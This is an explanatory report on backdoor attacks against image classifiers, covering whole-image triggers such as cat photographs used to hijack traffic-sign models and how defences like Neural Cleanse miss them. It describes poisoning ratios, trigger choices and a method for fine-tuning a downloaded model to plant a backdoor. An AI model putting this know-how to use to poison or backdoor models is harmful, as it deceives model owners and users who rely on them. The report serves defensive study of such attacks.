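# Backdoor defences for image classifiers and triggers that are whole, unrelated images

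## How image classifiers are backdoored and how defenders look for it

A backdoor, or Trojan, is behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present in the input. On all other inputs the model behaves much like a clean one, so ordinary testing is a poor way to find the backdoor. Researchers have been publishing defences since 2017, and they have tested most of them against a small mark on an otherwise ordinary picture. A trigger can also be a whole picture of something unrelated to the model's task. *Semantic Host-free Trojan Attack* (Harikumar, Do and colleagues, 2021), for example, used pictures of cats as triggers for a traffic-sign classifier. Whether a defence that works against small marks also works against whole-image triggers depends on what its designers assumed about triggers, and much of what they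 assumed comes from one early attack that used a sticker.

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list. Current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the picture through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple non-linear function to it. The results are the layer's activations for that picture. The last layer produces one probability per class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. A plain traffic-sign classifier has no label for "none of these", so it will output some traffic sign even when given a photograph of a cat.

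A training algorithm sets the network's weights using a large set of labelled pictures, the training data. It adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The algorithm cannot check whether a label is correct, so an attacker who adds examples with labels of their choosing can teach the network an extra rule. This attack is called data poisoning, and the poisoning ratio is the share of the training data made up of these added examples.

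### The stop sign and the sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built the standard example of a backdoored image classifier. They started from 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs in three broad classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign pictures, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign in each copy, and labelled the copies "speed limit". Then they trained a network on the originals and the altered copies.

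The finished network labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also put a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On pictures without a sticker, the network's average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a customer who checked only the average would have accepted it. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a gain on warning signs partly offset this in the average.

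The network can learn both the normal task and the backdoor rule because training minimises the sum of the losses on the clean and poisoned examples, and reducing one loss hardly increases the other when the sticker never appears in the clean examples. Gu and colleagues found that three groups of neurons in a late layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture. Several later defences look for similar traces of a backdoor inside the network.

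In this example, the stop-sign picture is the host, the ordinary input onto which the attacker stamps or blends something. The yellow square is the trigger. "Stop" is the source class, the host's true class, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly, here 89.3%. The attack success rate is the share of trigger inputs that the model assigns to the target class, here 90.3%. The yellow square is a host-embedded trigger because it works as part of another picture, whereas a host-free trigger is a complete image in itself.

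Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the stamping as a formula. Take a host *x*, a trigger *v* and a mask *m* that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else. Each pixel of the poisoned image is then

*x̃* = *m* · *v* + (1 − *m*) · *x*

A blended trigger replaces the 1 in the mask with a fraction between 0 and 1, which leaves a faint version of the trigger over the host. In tests on small images, the mask is usually tiny. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) follows the common setting, a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner, which covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels. If *m* equals 1 everywhere, nothing of the host remains, and in that sense a host-free trigger is the extreme case of the same formula. The formula doesn't capture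 that *v* can vary, since many different photographs of cats may activate the backdoor.

Guo and colleagues exclude hosts of the target class when calculating the success rate, because "speed limit" is already the correct label for a speed-limit sign with a sticker. With ten equally common classes, including them would give even a clean classifier a success rate of nearly 10%. A host-free trigger has no source class, so there is nothing to exclude, but a clean classifier still has to give the cat some label, which may happen to be the target class. The success rate should therefore be compared with how often a clean classifier also assigns the target class.

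### The two usual datasets

Gu and colleagues used American traffic signs and a network that locates the sign in a street scene before naming it. Most later work uses a simpler set-up, in which the picture shows one object and the network only has to name it. Two public datasets are used repeatedly in this research.

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) covers 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012) took its roughly 52,000 images from about ten hours of video filmed from a car. The images show only about 1,700 physical signs, with 30 frames of each, so images within a class tend to look alike. The images vary in size, and backdoor researchers commonly rescale them to 32 by 32 pixels, as in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020). The standard split has 39,209 images for training and 12,630 for testing.

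CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, also 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists its ten classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. An out-of-distribution image is of a kind that the classifier's training task does not cover. Each dataset can supply such images for classifiers trained on the other, such as a cat for a GTSRB classifier or a stop sign for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

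Researchers still use both datasets to evaluate new defences, including the one in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), but the datasets are easy. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the most common test bed was CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. When they reran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only one blocked the attacks while keeping clean accuracy high, so a good result on small images is weak evidence that a defence will work on larger ones.

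### Four points at which a defender can act

A defender's options depend on how the attacker got in. Guo and colleagues separate two situations. In the first, the attacker trains the model and hands it over, as when a company outsources training or downloads a finished network. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties, so this exposure is not rare. In the second situation, the attacker only contributes data, perhaps by leaving poisoned pictures on the web for someone to collect, and the victim trains the model.

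A victim who trains the model has the training data, and can try to find the poisoned examples, discard them and train on the rest. Activation clustering, which groups training examples by their activations, is one such defence. Some methods also change the training procedure so that the model does not learn the backdoor. Someone who buys a finished model can use neither approach, because they never see the training data and have no control over the training.

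The buyer can instead scan the model to determine whether it has a backdoor and, if possible, which class is the target. Most scans need the model's weights, though some need only its outputs. They usually also need some clean images, which are ordinary pictures for the task that the defender trusts to be free of triggers. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small change that makes the model assign all images to one class.

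Repair means changing the model so that the trigger stops working while the model stays accurate on clean images. The defender must be able to change the model's weights. Dunnett and colleagues assume that the defender also has a small set of clean images but no example of the trigger. The size of that set varies between defences. In the 2026 comparison, Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, gets 5% (2,500 images, if the percentage is of CIFAR-10's training set), while three other defences get 0.2%, 1% and 10%. A cautious owner can repair a model without scanning it first, but risks losing some accuracy needlessly if the model has no backdoor.

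The last opportunity to catch a backdoor comes when the model is already in use. A screen checks each incoming picture and rejects those that seem to carry a trigger. STRIP, for example, blends the incoming picture with clean ones and measures how much the output varies. The defender must be able to run the model and usually needs some clean images to set a threshold. The check must also be fast, and Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where a slow check is useless. A screen can let triggers through or reject ordinary pictures, so a single detection rate is a poor measure of how well it works.

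In the survey by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of defences act on a finished model, a group that includes scans, repairs and screens. Another 33% act during training, and fewer than 5% clean the data before training or combine stages.

A defender who filters training data or screens inputs has the trigger somewhere among the ordinary images, but one who scans or repairs a finished model has only the weights and clean images from the task. This difference matters a great deal when the trigger is an unrelated image, because a trusted set of traffic-sign photographs, for example, will not contain a cat. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) argued in *Neural Trojans* that testing has the same limit, because a buyer who knows only the legitimate kind of input can test only with that kind and so never sets off the backdoor.

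### Two assumptions that often run together

Liu and colleagues had also built a host-free trigger, in the same year as the sticker. Their network classified handwritten digits. They added 864 images of the digit 4 in printed computer fonts to 60,000 handwritten training examples, and gave all the printed 4s one label of the attacker's choosing. They repeated this for each of the ten possible labels. On average 99.2% of new printed 4s produced the chosen label, and clean accuracy was 97.77%, against 97.97% for an honest network. (One of the ten labels was "4" itself, which an honest network would probably have output anyway.)

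Unlike the sticker, the printed 4 works as a trigger without being added to another image. Either kind of trigger may or may not look like the training data, which gives four possible combinations.

| | Trigger outside the training distribution | Trigger inside the training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs a host** | A yellow sticker on a stop sign | Black-framed glasses on a face |
| **Needs no host** | A photograph of a cat, given to a traffic-sign classifier | A "keep right" sign that the attacker has labelled "keep left" |

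The glasses come from a 2017 attack on face recognition that Guo and colleagues describe. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with about one poisoned picture in ten thousand. Glasses are also fairly common in ordinary photographs of faces. Both host-free examples in the table come from Harikumar and colleagues. The "keep right" sign fits its category least neatly, because they removed that class from the classifier's list before using its pictures as triggers. It counts as inside the distribution because it is a German traffic sign from the same dataset as the rest, though the classifier has no label for it.

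Liu and colleagues thought an attacker should stay on the left of the table, because a trigger from the legitimate distribution would lower clean accuracy and be noticed in testing. That holds if the tester has such pictures. The argument is weaker for a class left out of the classifier's labels, since a tester working from those labels would have no reason to try it.

A search for a small added pattern assumes that the pattern was added to a host image, so it may go wrong anywhere in the bottom row. How well a check for inputs unlike the training data works depends on the column. In principle, it should catch the cat more easily than the sticker, because a stop sign with a sticker on it still looks mostly like a stop sign.

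The great majority of published tests fall in the top row. The two attacks that Abad and colleagues found most often in defence papers, the stamped patch of *BadNets* and the blended trigger, both need a host image. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defences, classifies every attack by how the trigger combines with the host image and has no category for a trigger without a host.

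## The 2021 experiment with whole unrelated images as triggers

Harikumar and colleagues at Deakin University in Australia wanted a trigger that an attacker could use in the physical world and that existing defences would miss. They saw problems with two earlier alternatives to the patch. The input-aware attack of 2020 computes a different pattern for each host image, so an attacker would need a new pattern whenever the camera angle or the light changed. Another attack uses rare images from one of the classifier's own classes, but traffic signs of the same class look so alike that few are rare. An attacker can avoid both problems by showing the camera an everyday object, such as a cat.

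### The two attacks

Harikumar and colleagues define two attacks, which differ in where the triggers come from. In what they call the "host-free out-of-distribution" attack, here the unrelated-image attack, the triggers have nothing to do with the classifier's task. Suppose the ordinary training set *D* contains *M* labelled images from a distribution *P*, such as pictures of traffic signs. The attacker chooses another distribution *P′*, such as photographs of cats, draws *N* images from it, with *N* much smaller than *M*, and labels them all with the target class *t*. The model then trains on

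*D′* = *D* ∪ {(*x′*, *t*) for each of the *N* trigger images *x′*}

The definition requires that no image can come from both distributions, or supp(*P*) ∩ supp(*P′*) = ∅. The trained classifier *f* should satisfy two conditions:

*f*(*x*) = *y* for every *x* from *P*, where *y* is its true label

*f*(*x′*) = *t* for every *x′* from *P′*

The condition on triggers covers every cat, not only the *N* cats in the training set. Neither condition covers images from outside both distributions, such as a dog shown to a traffic-sign classifier that learned to label cats as stop signs.

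The "host-free out-of-class-distribution" attack, which this report calls the left-out-class attack, takes its triggers from a class *c* that resembles the training data. The attacker removes *c* from the list of labels and puts some of its images back under the target label *t*. The classifier should then label every image of *c* as *t* and get all the other classes right. Harikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a *c* that looks like the target class, such as hexagonal stop signs where real ones are octagonal. Someone glancing through the training data might not notice the added images.

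### Triggers defined by what they show

A yellow square looks nearly the same each time, so the network only has to respond to one pattern. Photographs of cats differ in colour, pose and background, and two of them may have almost no pixel values in common. For a new photograph of a cat to work as a trigger, the network must have learned something that the cats in the training photographs share. In this sense, Harikumar and colleagues call their triggers fixed in "semantic space" but not in pixel space.

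Harikumar and colleagues compare their attack with an earlier one by Chen and colleagues, in which the trigger is a single fixed picture, such as one particular "keep right" sign, or a slightly noisy copy of it. Neither attack needs a host image to carry the trigger. Chen's attacker has to present something very close to the original picture, but an attacker who used cats as the trigger can take a new photograph of a cat after the model is in service.

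Other researchers use "semantic" for a natural feature inside an ordinary picture. *DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper presenting a backdoor detection method, describes an attack in which the model mislabels a ram only when the ram stands in a green meadow. The meadow is a natural part of the picture rather than something stamped onto it, but it works as a trigger only when the picture also shows a ram, so it is closer to a host-embedded trigger than to a whole, unrelated image such as a picture of a cat.

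Harikumar and colleagues had two reasons to expect defences to fail. Neural Cleanse looks for a small change, but a trigger such as a photograph of a cat fills the whole frame. STRIP relies on a fixed trigger surviving when the input is blended with clean pictures, but blending should weaken a photograph of a cat about as much as any other photograph. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already made the similar point that STRIP and defences that reconstruct triggers assume the attacker adds something to the input.

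They also gave a more general reason. Training on cats labelled "stop" extends the region of images that the network treats as stop signs, so any cat may fall inside it. They thought this would make the attack harder for "any defense mechanism" to deal with, but the argument does not support so broad a claim. Fine-Pruning, for example, assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that are idle on clean images, which could be as true when the trigger is a cat as when it is a sticker. The paper does not discuss activation clustering.

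### Design and results

For the unrelated-image attack, Harikumar and colleagues took the triggers for each dataset's classifiers from the other dataset. The traffic-sign classifiers, trained on GTSRB, had images of cats or trucks from CIFAR-10 as triggers, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers had images of stop signs or "main road" signs from GTSRB. Combining each of the two trigger classes with five target classes gave ten backdoored models per dataset. The targets included "stop" and "no passing" for the traffic-sign models, and airplane and dog for the CIFAR-10 models. The researchers also trained ten clean models for comparison.

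The attack needed only 50 trigger images for each GTSRB model and 25 for each CIFAR-10 model. Relative to the standard training sets, these are poisoning ratios of about 0.13% and 0.05%. For Liu and colleagues' printed digits, the ratio was about 1.4%.

For the left-out-class attack, Harikumar and colleagues trained only one model per dataset, each with 25 trigger images. They removed the "keep right" class from GTSRB and used its images as triggers for "keep left". For CIFAR-10, they removed the automobile class and used its images as triggers for "truck".

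The researchers measured the attack success rate on the trigger images used in training and again on new images of the same kind. The figures for the unrelated-image attack and the clean models are averages.

| Classifier | Trigger images | Backdoored models | Clean accuracy | Success on training triggers | Success on new triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | None (clean models) | – | 98.12% | – | – |
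| GTSRB | Cats or trucks | 10 | 98.10% | 100% | 81.46% |
| GTSRB without "keep right" | "Keep right" signs | 1 | 98.05% | 100% | 90.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | None (clean models) | – | 87.22% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Stop or "main road" signs | 10 | 87.06% | 100% | 90.82% |
| CIFAR-10 without automobiles | Automobiles | 1 | 87.61% | 100% | 82.60% |

The unrelated-image attack barely changed clean accuracy. Accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points on GTSRB, which would be two or three pictures in the standard test set, and by 0.16 points on CIFAR-10, which would be 16 pictures. The CIFAR-10 model with a left-out class scored higher than the clean models, but its task was easier because it had nine classes to tell apart instead of ten.

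The 100% success on training triggers shows only that the networks memorised a few dozen pictures. Success on new triggers is a better test of whether a kind of object acts as the trigger. This success rate was about 91% in both experiments that used traffic signs as triggers and about 82% in both that used CIFAR-10 photographs, regardless of the classifier's task. Harikumar and colleagues suggest that signs vary less than the CIFAR-10 objects, so a small sample covers more of their variety. Consistent with this, adding more trigger images in training mainly improved success on new ones. They warn that adding too many can lower clean accuracy and reveal the attack.

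The ten GTSRB models varied considerably around the average of 81.46%. The paper gives their spread as 0.0796, which is probably a fraction and so means about 8 percentage points. If so, some of the models fell below 80%, although Harikumar and colleagues describe the attack as working at least 80% of the time. They also chose the number of trigger images by comparing the same accuracies they later reported, which may have inflated the results slightly.

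The paper does not report how often a clean model gives the trigger images the target label. In the unrelated-image attack, a clean model gives each cat image one label, so its success rate averaged across five different target classes cannot exceed 20%, far below 81%. The left-out-class attack has no such limit, because each dataset has only one target class and it resembles the trigger. A clean classifier with no label for automobiles might well classify many of them as trucks, so it is unclear how much of the 82.60% is due to the backdoor.

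### The attacker's control over training

Harikumar and colleagues mention both poisoned downloads and dishonest model suppliers, but their experiment fits the supplier better. A training algorithm works through the data in small groups called batches, and they set the number of trigger images per batch at one for GTSRB and three for CIFAR-10. If every batch contained that many, each trigger image appeared about three times per pass through the GTSRB data and about 47 times per pass through CIFAR-10. An image that a victim collected from the web would normally appear once per pass. An attacker who could only contribute data might add many copies of each image, but duplicates are easier to spot. The experiment therefore does not show that adding 25 stop sign images to someone else's training set would be enough to plant a backdoor.

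They also did not test the attack with a camera, although Gu and colleagues had done so with the Post-it note. They argue that the attack would be easy to carry out with everyday objects, but all their triggers were small pictures from the two datasets. They ran Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning and STRIP on the finished models and report that the attack gets past all three defences. They did not test activation clustering.

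### Later experiments by other teams

No one appears to have published a replication of this experiment. The CV of Harikumar, the first author, lists the paper as a 2021 preprint with no later version. Two other teams have since built similar attacks without citing the paper.

The closer of the two comes from Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*. To test a detector, they made backdoored models by adding unrelated images to one randomly chosen class. For CIFAR-10, they added a whole group of related classes, such as fruit and vegetables, from its sister dataset, CIFAR-100. They also used Imagenette (ten classes of photographs from ImageNet), Imagewoof (dog breeds) and VGGFace2 (faces). For each dataset, they trained 14 backdoored and 14 clean models.

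The average attack success rate was 90% on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, 94% on Imagewoof and 96% on VGGFace2. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, Berta and colleagues also gave the trigger images to clean models, which assigned them to the target class about as often as chance would predict. They had excluded the unrelated class that a clean model was most likely to put in the target class. The attack also worked on other network designs, with success rates on CIFAR-10 of 92% for a wide residual network and 78% for a vision transformer.

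These results make it unlikely that the 2021 success rates arose only because the images were tiny or the classifiers were weak. Harikumar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models were only 87% accurate, whereas Berta and colleagues' standard ones reached 94% and still had a working backdoor. But Berta and colleagues added thousands of images per CIFAR-10 model, so they did not test whether a few dozen would be enough.

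They also examined how a backdoored model treats unrelated images that are not triggers, which the 2021 definitions leave open. Many of their models tended to assign out-of-distribution images in general, not just the trigger images, to the poisoned class. A traffic-sign classifier trained with 50 cat images may likewise have learned something closer to "not a traffic sign" than to "cat". Success on new cats would fit either explanation, and Harikumar and colleagues report no test with other unrelated images, such as dogs. A backdoor with such a broad trigger would be easier to set off, deliberately or by accident. A tester would also be more likely to find it by chance, although a clean model may also favour certain classes for unrelated images.

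Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks*, built a version of the left-out-class attack that needs no access to the original training. They call it "trigger-free" because they add no pattern to the image. Their attacker downloads a finished model, trains it a little further on the trigger images alone and uploads it again. In their example, the model controls a door and the triggers are photographs of Alice, who is not registered. After the attack, the model recognises Alice as Candy, a registered user.

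Training only on Alice's photographs would soon make the model classify everyone as Candy. Wang and colleagues prevent this by adding terms to the loss that penalise the new model when its outputs drift from those of the original, when it relies on different parts of the picture, or when it changes weights that mattered to the original. They tested the method on CIFAR-100, faces and handwritten digits, each time leaving some classes out of the original model. The method took between 85 and 137 seconds on a machine with one graphics card.

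The researchers did not expect success rates near 100%, and counted the attack as complete if its success rate was comparable to the original model's accuracy on clean images. This meant a success rate of about 63.1% was enough for CIFAR-100, while digits required about 98.7%. They plotted the success rates without giving exact figures, and described them as relatively high. They expected the attack to evade defences that look for triggers, but did not test it against any.

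## Neural Cleanse: searching for a small trigger

Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) scans a trained model for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct the trigger. It is designed to show both what the trigger looks like and which class is the target. The defender needs only the model and some correctly labelled clean images.

The method rests on a difference in effort. Making a clean traffic-sign classifier label every picture "speed limit" takes a large change to each picture, because the change has to overcome everything that identifies the original sign. In a backdoored classifier, a sticker is enough. Write *δᵢ* for the smallest change that sends all images to label *i*, and |*T*| for the size of the trigger. If *t* is the target class, Wang and colleagues expect that

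*δₜ* ≤ |*T*| ≪ *δᵢ* for every other label *i*

The first inequality holds for any trigger that works on all images, because adding the trigger is one way to make the change. The second is an assumption about attackers, who should prefer small triggers because people are less likely to notice them.

### Reconstructing a trigger for each label

Trigger inversion means searching by optimisation for a small change that sends all images to one class. Wang and colleagues describe the change with the same formula that describes stamping a trigger onto a host:

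*x′* = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *Δ*

Here *x* is a clean image, and *Δ*, a pattern the size of the whole image, replaces the trigger *v*. The defender doesn't know the attacker's mask or pattern and has to search for both. The mask can take any value from 0 to 1 at each pixel, so the search can adjust it gradually. Its size, |*m*|, is the sum of these values. On a 32 by 32 pixel image, the mask for an opaque 4 by 4 patch has size 16, and a mask that hides the entire image has size 1,024.

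For a candidate label *t*, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

*ℓ*(*t*, *f*(*x′*)) + *λ* · |*m*|

over the set of clean images. The first term is a loss that falls as the model *f* assigns more of the altered images to *t*. The second penalises large masks. Without it, the search could simply cover each image with a picture of class *t*. The number *λ* sets the balance between the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the change still sends more than 99% of the clean images to *t*. At each step, the algorithm calculates how the total would respond to a small change in each mask and pattern value, moves the values in the direction that lowers the total, and then repeats the process.

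The defender runs this search once for every label, so a GTSRB model needs 43 searches and a CIFAR-10 model needs ten. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the full procedure took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping all the searches early and finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones.

### The anomaly index

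The searches give one mask size per label, and the defender must then decide whether any of them is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues calculate each size's distance from the median size. They use the median of those distances to measure the spread, because a few extreme values hardly affect it. They multiply this spread by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by the scaled spread. The test flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

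The published code includes a backdoored traffic-sign model as an example. The median mask size for this model is 64.47, the normalised deviation is 13.24, and one label has a mask of only 16.12. Its index is therefore

(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

This is well above 2, and the test flags no other label. In this model, the test flags a label only if its mask is smaller than 64.47 − 2 × 13.24, or about 38, roughly the area of a 6 by 6 patch.

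The index compares labels with one another, so it needs a good number of labels without backdoors. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, showed that the test can never flag a model with two classes. The median of two sizes lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it, and the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. Wang and colleagues gave separate triggers to several GTSRB labels and found that detection also became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 labels had one.

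### Results on stamped triggers

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They trained four of them as in *BadNets*, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. One of these classified handwritten digits, one classified traffic signs, and the other two classified faces. The remaining two models were face-recognition models from an earlier attack, the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker chooses a trigger that strongly activates particular neurons. Those triggers covered 7% of the image.

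All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean models had one below 2. The test flagged the true target class every time, but it also wrongly flagged 23 other labels in the model with 1,283 labels and one in a Trojan Attack model. There was little evidence about false alarms on clean models, because the two Trojan Attack models came from the same clean model, leaving only five different clean models to test. A test that wrongly flagged 30% of clean models would still flag none of the five about one time in six.

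Wang and colleagues also used the reconstructed triggers to repair the models. They briefly retrained each model on clean images, adding the reconstructed trigger to some of them but keeping the correct labels. In the traffic-sign model, this cut the attack success rate from 97.40% to 0.14%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.51% to 92.91%. Retraining on clean images alone left the success rate at 95.69%, so the repair worked only because the search had found something close to the real trigger.

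Larger triggers were harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on the traffic signs, the reconstructed mask grew too. Once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the mask no longer stood out from those for other labels. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the model with 1,283 labels. This limit depends on how large a change the labels without a backdoor need, which tends to be greater when there are more labels.

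A faint trigger can also have a large mask if it covers enough of the image. A mask with the value 0.1 at all 1,024 pixels has a size of about 102, well above the median of 64 in the traffic-sign example. *PoisHygiene* (Guo, Kong and Liu, 2020) spread semi-transparent noise over whole images, and Neural Cleanse missed the target label at every transparency tested.

### Where the method assumes a host

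Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as a hidden pattern that causes unexpected behaviour "if and only if a specific trigger is added to an input". They explicitly exclude attacks that give a whole image the wrong label, which they call adversarial poisoning. Their example is a picture of Barack Obama's face labelled "Bill Gates". A photograph of a cat labelled "stop" is closer to this excluded case than to their definition, so Neural Cleanse could miss it without contradicting their claims. But someone who downloads a model cannot know which kind of attack to expect.

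The search relies on the same assumption, because *x* is always a clean image from the model's own task. To turn a traffic sign into a complete photograph of a cat, the mask must equal 1 everywhere, which gives it a size of 1,024. The inequality *δₜ* ≤ |*T*| still holds but gives the defender no information, because no mask can be larger than 1,024.

Every label also has a solution of that size, even in a clean model, because the search can cover the input with a picture that the model already assigns to the label, such as an ordinary stop sign for "stop". Covering the input with a cat takes just as large a mask, so a backdoor that needs the whole cat doesn't give the target class a smaller mask than the other labels. The search will usually find a much smaller mask for the target class, but that mask will exploit the model's ordinary weaknesses, as the masks for the other labels do.

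### Whether part of the image would be enough

This argument is incomplete because the search does not have to reproduce the whole cat. If pasting an ear or a patch of fur onto a traffic sign were enough to make the model output the target label, the mask might be small enough for Neural Cleanse to flag.

In some of the original results, the reconstructed trigger was much smaller than the real one. The real triggers in the two Trojan Attack models had mask sizes of 3,481 and 3,598, but the search found masks of 311 and 574 that also worked, about 9% and 16% of the original sizes. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the way this attack targets particular neurons, which also affects others and lets a wider range of patterns set off the backdoor.

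Harikumar and colleagues instead trained their networks on poisoned data in the ordinary way, as in *BadNets*. In the four models that Wang and colleagues trained like this, the reconstructed masks were between 30% and 92% of the original size, with the highest figure for traffic signs. In the experiment with larger squares, if a small corner of a 16 by 16 white square had been enough to set off the backdoor, the search could have used that corner, and the target class would still have stood out.

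All these triggers also had an advantage over a cat, because the network was trained on images that contained both the trigger and the usual subject. For example, a network trained on many signs whose labels change when a sticker is present learns that the sticker overrides the sign. A network trained on 50 complete photographs of cats has no examples with both a cat and a traffic sign, so it isn't taught which should determine the label. If a cat's ear appears in one corner of a sign image, the network may well still label the image by the sign. A fragment would be even less useful if the network had learned something like "not a traffic sign", a possibility that Berta and colleagues' results raise, because the patch would then have to hide most of the sign.

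Harikumar and colleagues' test of STRIP provides some indirect evidence against a fragment of a trigger image working as a trigger. When they blended the trigger images (cats and signs) with clean pictures, the model's outputs usually varied about as much as they did for ordinary images, so the blended triggers did not reliably control the label. This does not rule out a fragment that works, because an opaque patch is different from a blend.

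Even a fragment that worked would have to be unusually small compared with the solutions for other labels. In the traffic-sign example, it would have to fit into roughly 6 by 6 pixels and change the label of nearly every sign. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can find an effective trigger for any CIFAR-10 class, including classes without a backdoor, and that the one for "airplane" looked like an actual airplane. A piece of a cat would therefore have to work at a much smaller size than pieces of the objects that the classifier was built to recognise.

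### Results on whole-image triggers

Harikumar and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their 20 models with unrelated-image triggers and on the two left-out-class models, using the recommended threshold of 2. Neural Cleanse never identified the true target class.

| Attack | Classifier | Models | Flagged for the target class | Flagged only for a wrong class | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated image | GTSRB | 10 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
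| Unrelated image | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Left-out class | GTSRB | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Left-out class | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If a small fragment of the trigger image were generally enough to activate the backdoor, Neural Cleanse should have flagged the target class in at least some of these models. The target's mask could still have been somewhat smaller than average without being small enough to be flagged. The target class's rank by mask size among all the labels would be more informative than the flags alone.

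Harikumar and colleagues suggest that Neural Cleanse "may be behaving more randomly" on their models, and the results are consistent with this. Neural Cleanse flagged ten of the 22 models, but never the correct label. If each flag had fallen on a random label, fewer than one correct flag would be expected, so finding none is not evidence that the target class was harder to flag than any other.

They also tested Chen and colleagues' attack, which uses a single fixed picture as the trigger, and report that it evaded Neural Cleanse equally well. This suggests that the search fails because the trigger is large, and that evading it does not require a variety of cat photographs. The evidence is limited to one model per dataset.

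Guo, Kong and Liu had reported a similar failure a year earlier. They trained traffic-sign models to give one label to images of airplanes, dogs or McDonald's signs, among others, and classed this as poisoning, the category that Wang and colleagues had set aside. The models gave the chosen label to between 96.5% and 98.6% of new images of these kinds. Clean models gave it to no more than 1%, so the result was not simply due to how the classifier treats unfamiliar images. In their comparison on five datasets, including GTSRB and CIFAR-10, the wrongly labelled images made up 4% to 8% of the training inputs, a far larger share than in the 2021 experiment. Guo, Kong and Liu state that Neural Cleanse could not identify the affected label in these models, but they do not report anomaly indices or how many models it flagged for another label.

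### What a flag for the wrong class is worth

A flag for the wrong class could still help a buyer who rejects every flagged model. If Neural Cleanse rarely flagged clean models, this buyer would have had good reason to reject six of the ten GTSRB models with unrelated-image triggers, even though the flags named the wrong class.

Someone who wants to repair the model is worse off, because the method would supply a reconstructed trigger for the wrong class. Retraining the model to ignore that pattern would probably do little to stop the cat images from triggering the backdoor. Guo, Kong and Liu found that retraining on clean images alone reduced the success rate of their wrongly labelled images on GTSRB only from 95.72% to 81.5%. Adding an irrelevant patch to some of the clean images might not work much better, although nobody appears to have tested this. The owner could then believe the backdoor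 was gone when it still worked.

Even the buyer can learn little from the 60% without the rate for clean models. Harikumar and colleagues trained clean models to compare accuracy, but their table of Neural Cleanse results includes only backdoored ones, and they give no false-alarm rate. If the test also flags 60% of clean GTSRB models, a flagged model is no more likely to have a backdoor than an unflagged one.

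Another experiment suggests that false alarms on GTSRB can be common. Qiu and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored version of each of four large networks on both GTSRB and CIFAR-10, with a small patch as the trigger. On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse flagged both versions of two networks and neither version of the other two, so it raised a false alarm on two of the four clean models. On CIFAR-10, it missed the backdoor in three of the networks and was right about the fourth.

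Four clean models are too few to give a reliable rate, and these networks differ from the ones Harikumar and colleagues used, so the results cannot replace the missing comparison. They do show a similar pattern in models without a whole-image trigger, with more flags on GTSRB and more misses on CIFAR-10. The 2021 table has no row for a small patch on the same network, so Neural Cleanse could have missed some of the 70% of CIFAR-10 models it did not flag because of the network's design rather than the trigger.

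A rough calculation gives another reason for caution. If the mask sizes for innocent labels followed a normal distribution, each label would have about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two deviations below the median. With 43 independent labels, the chance that at least one does so is

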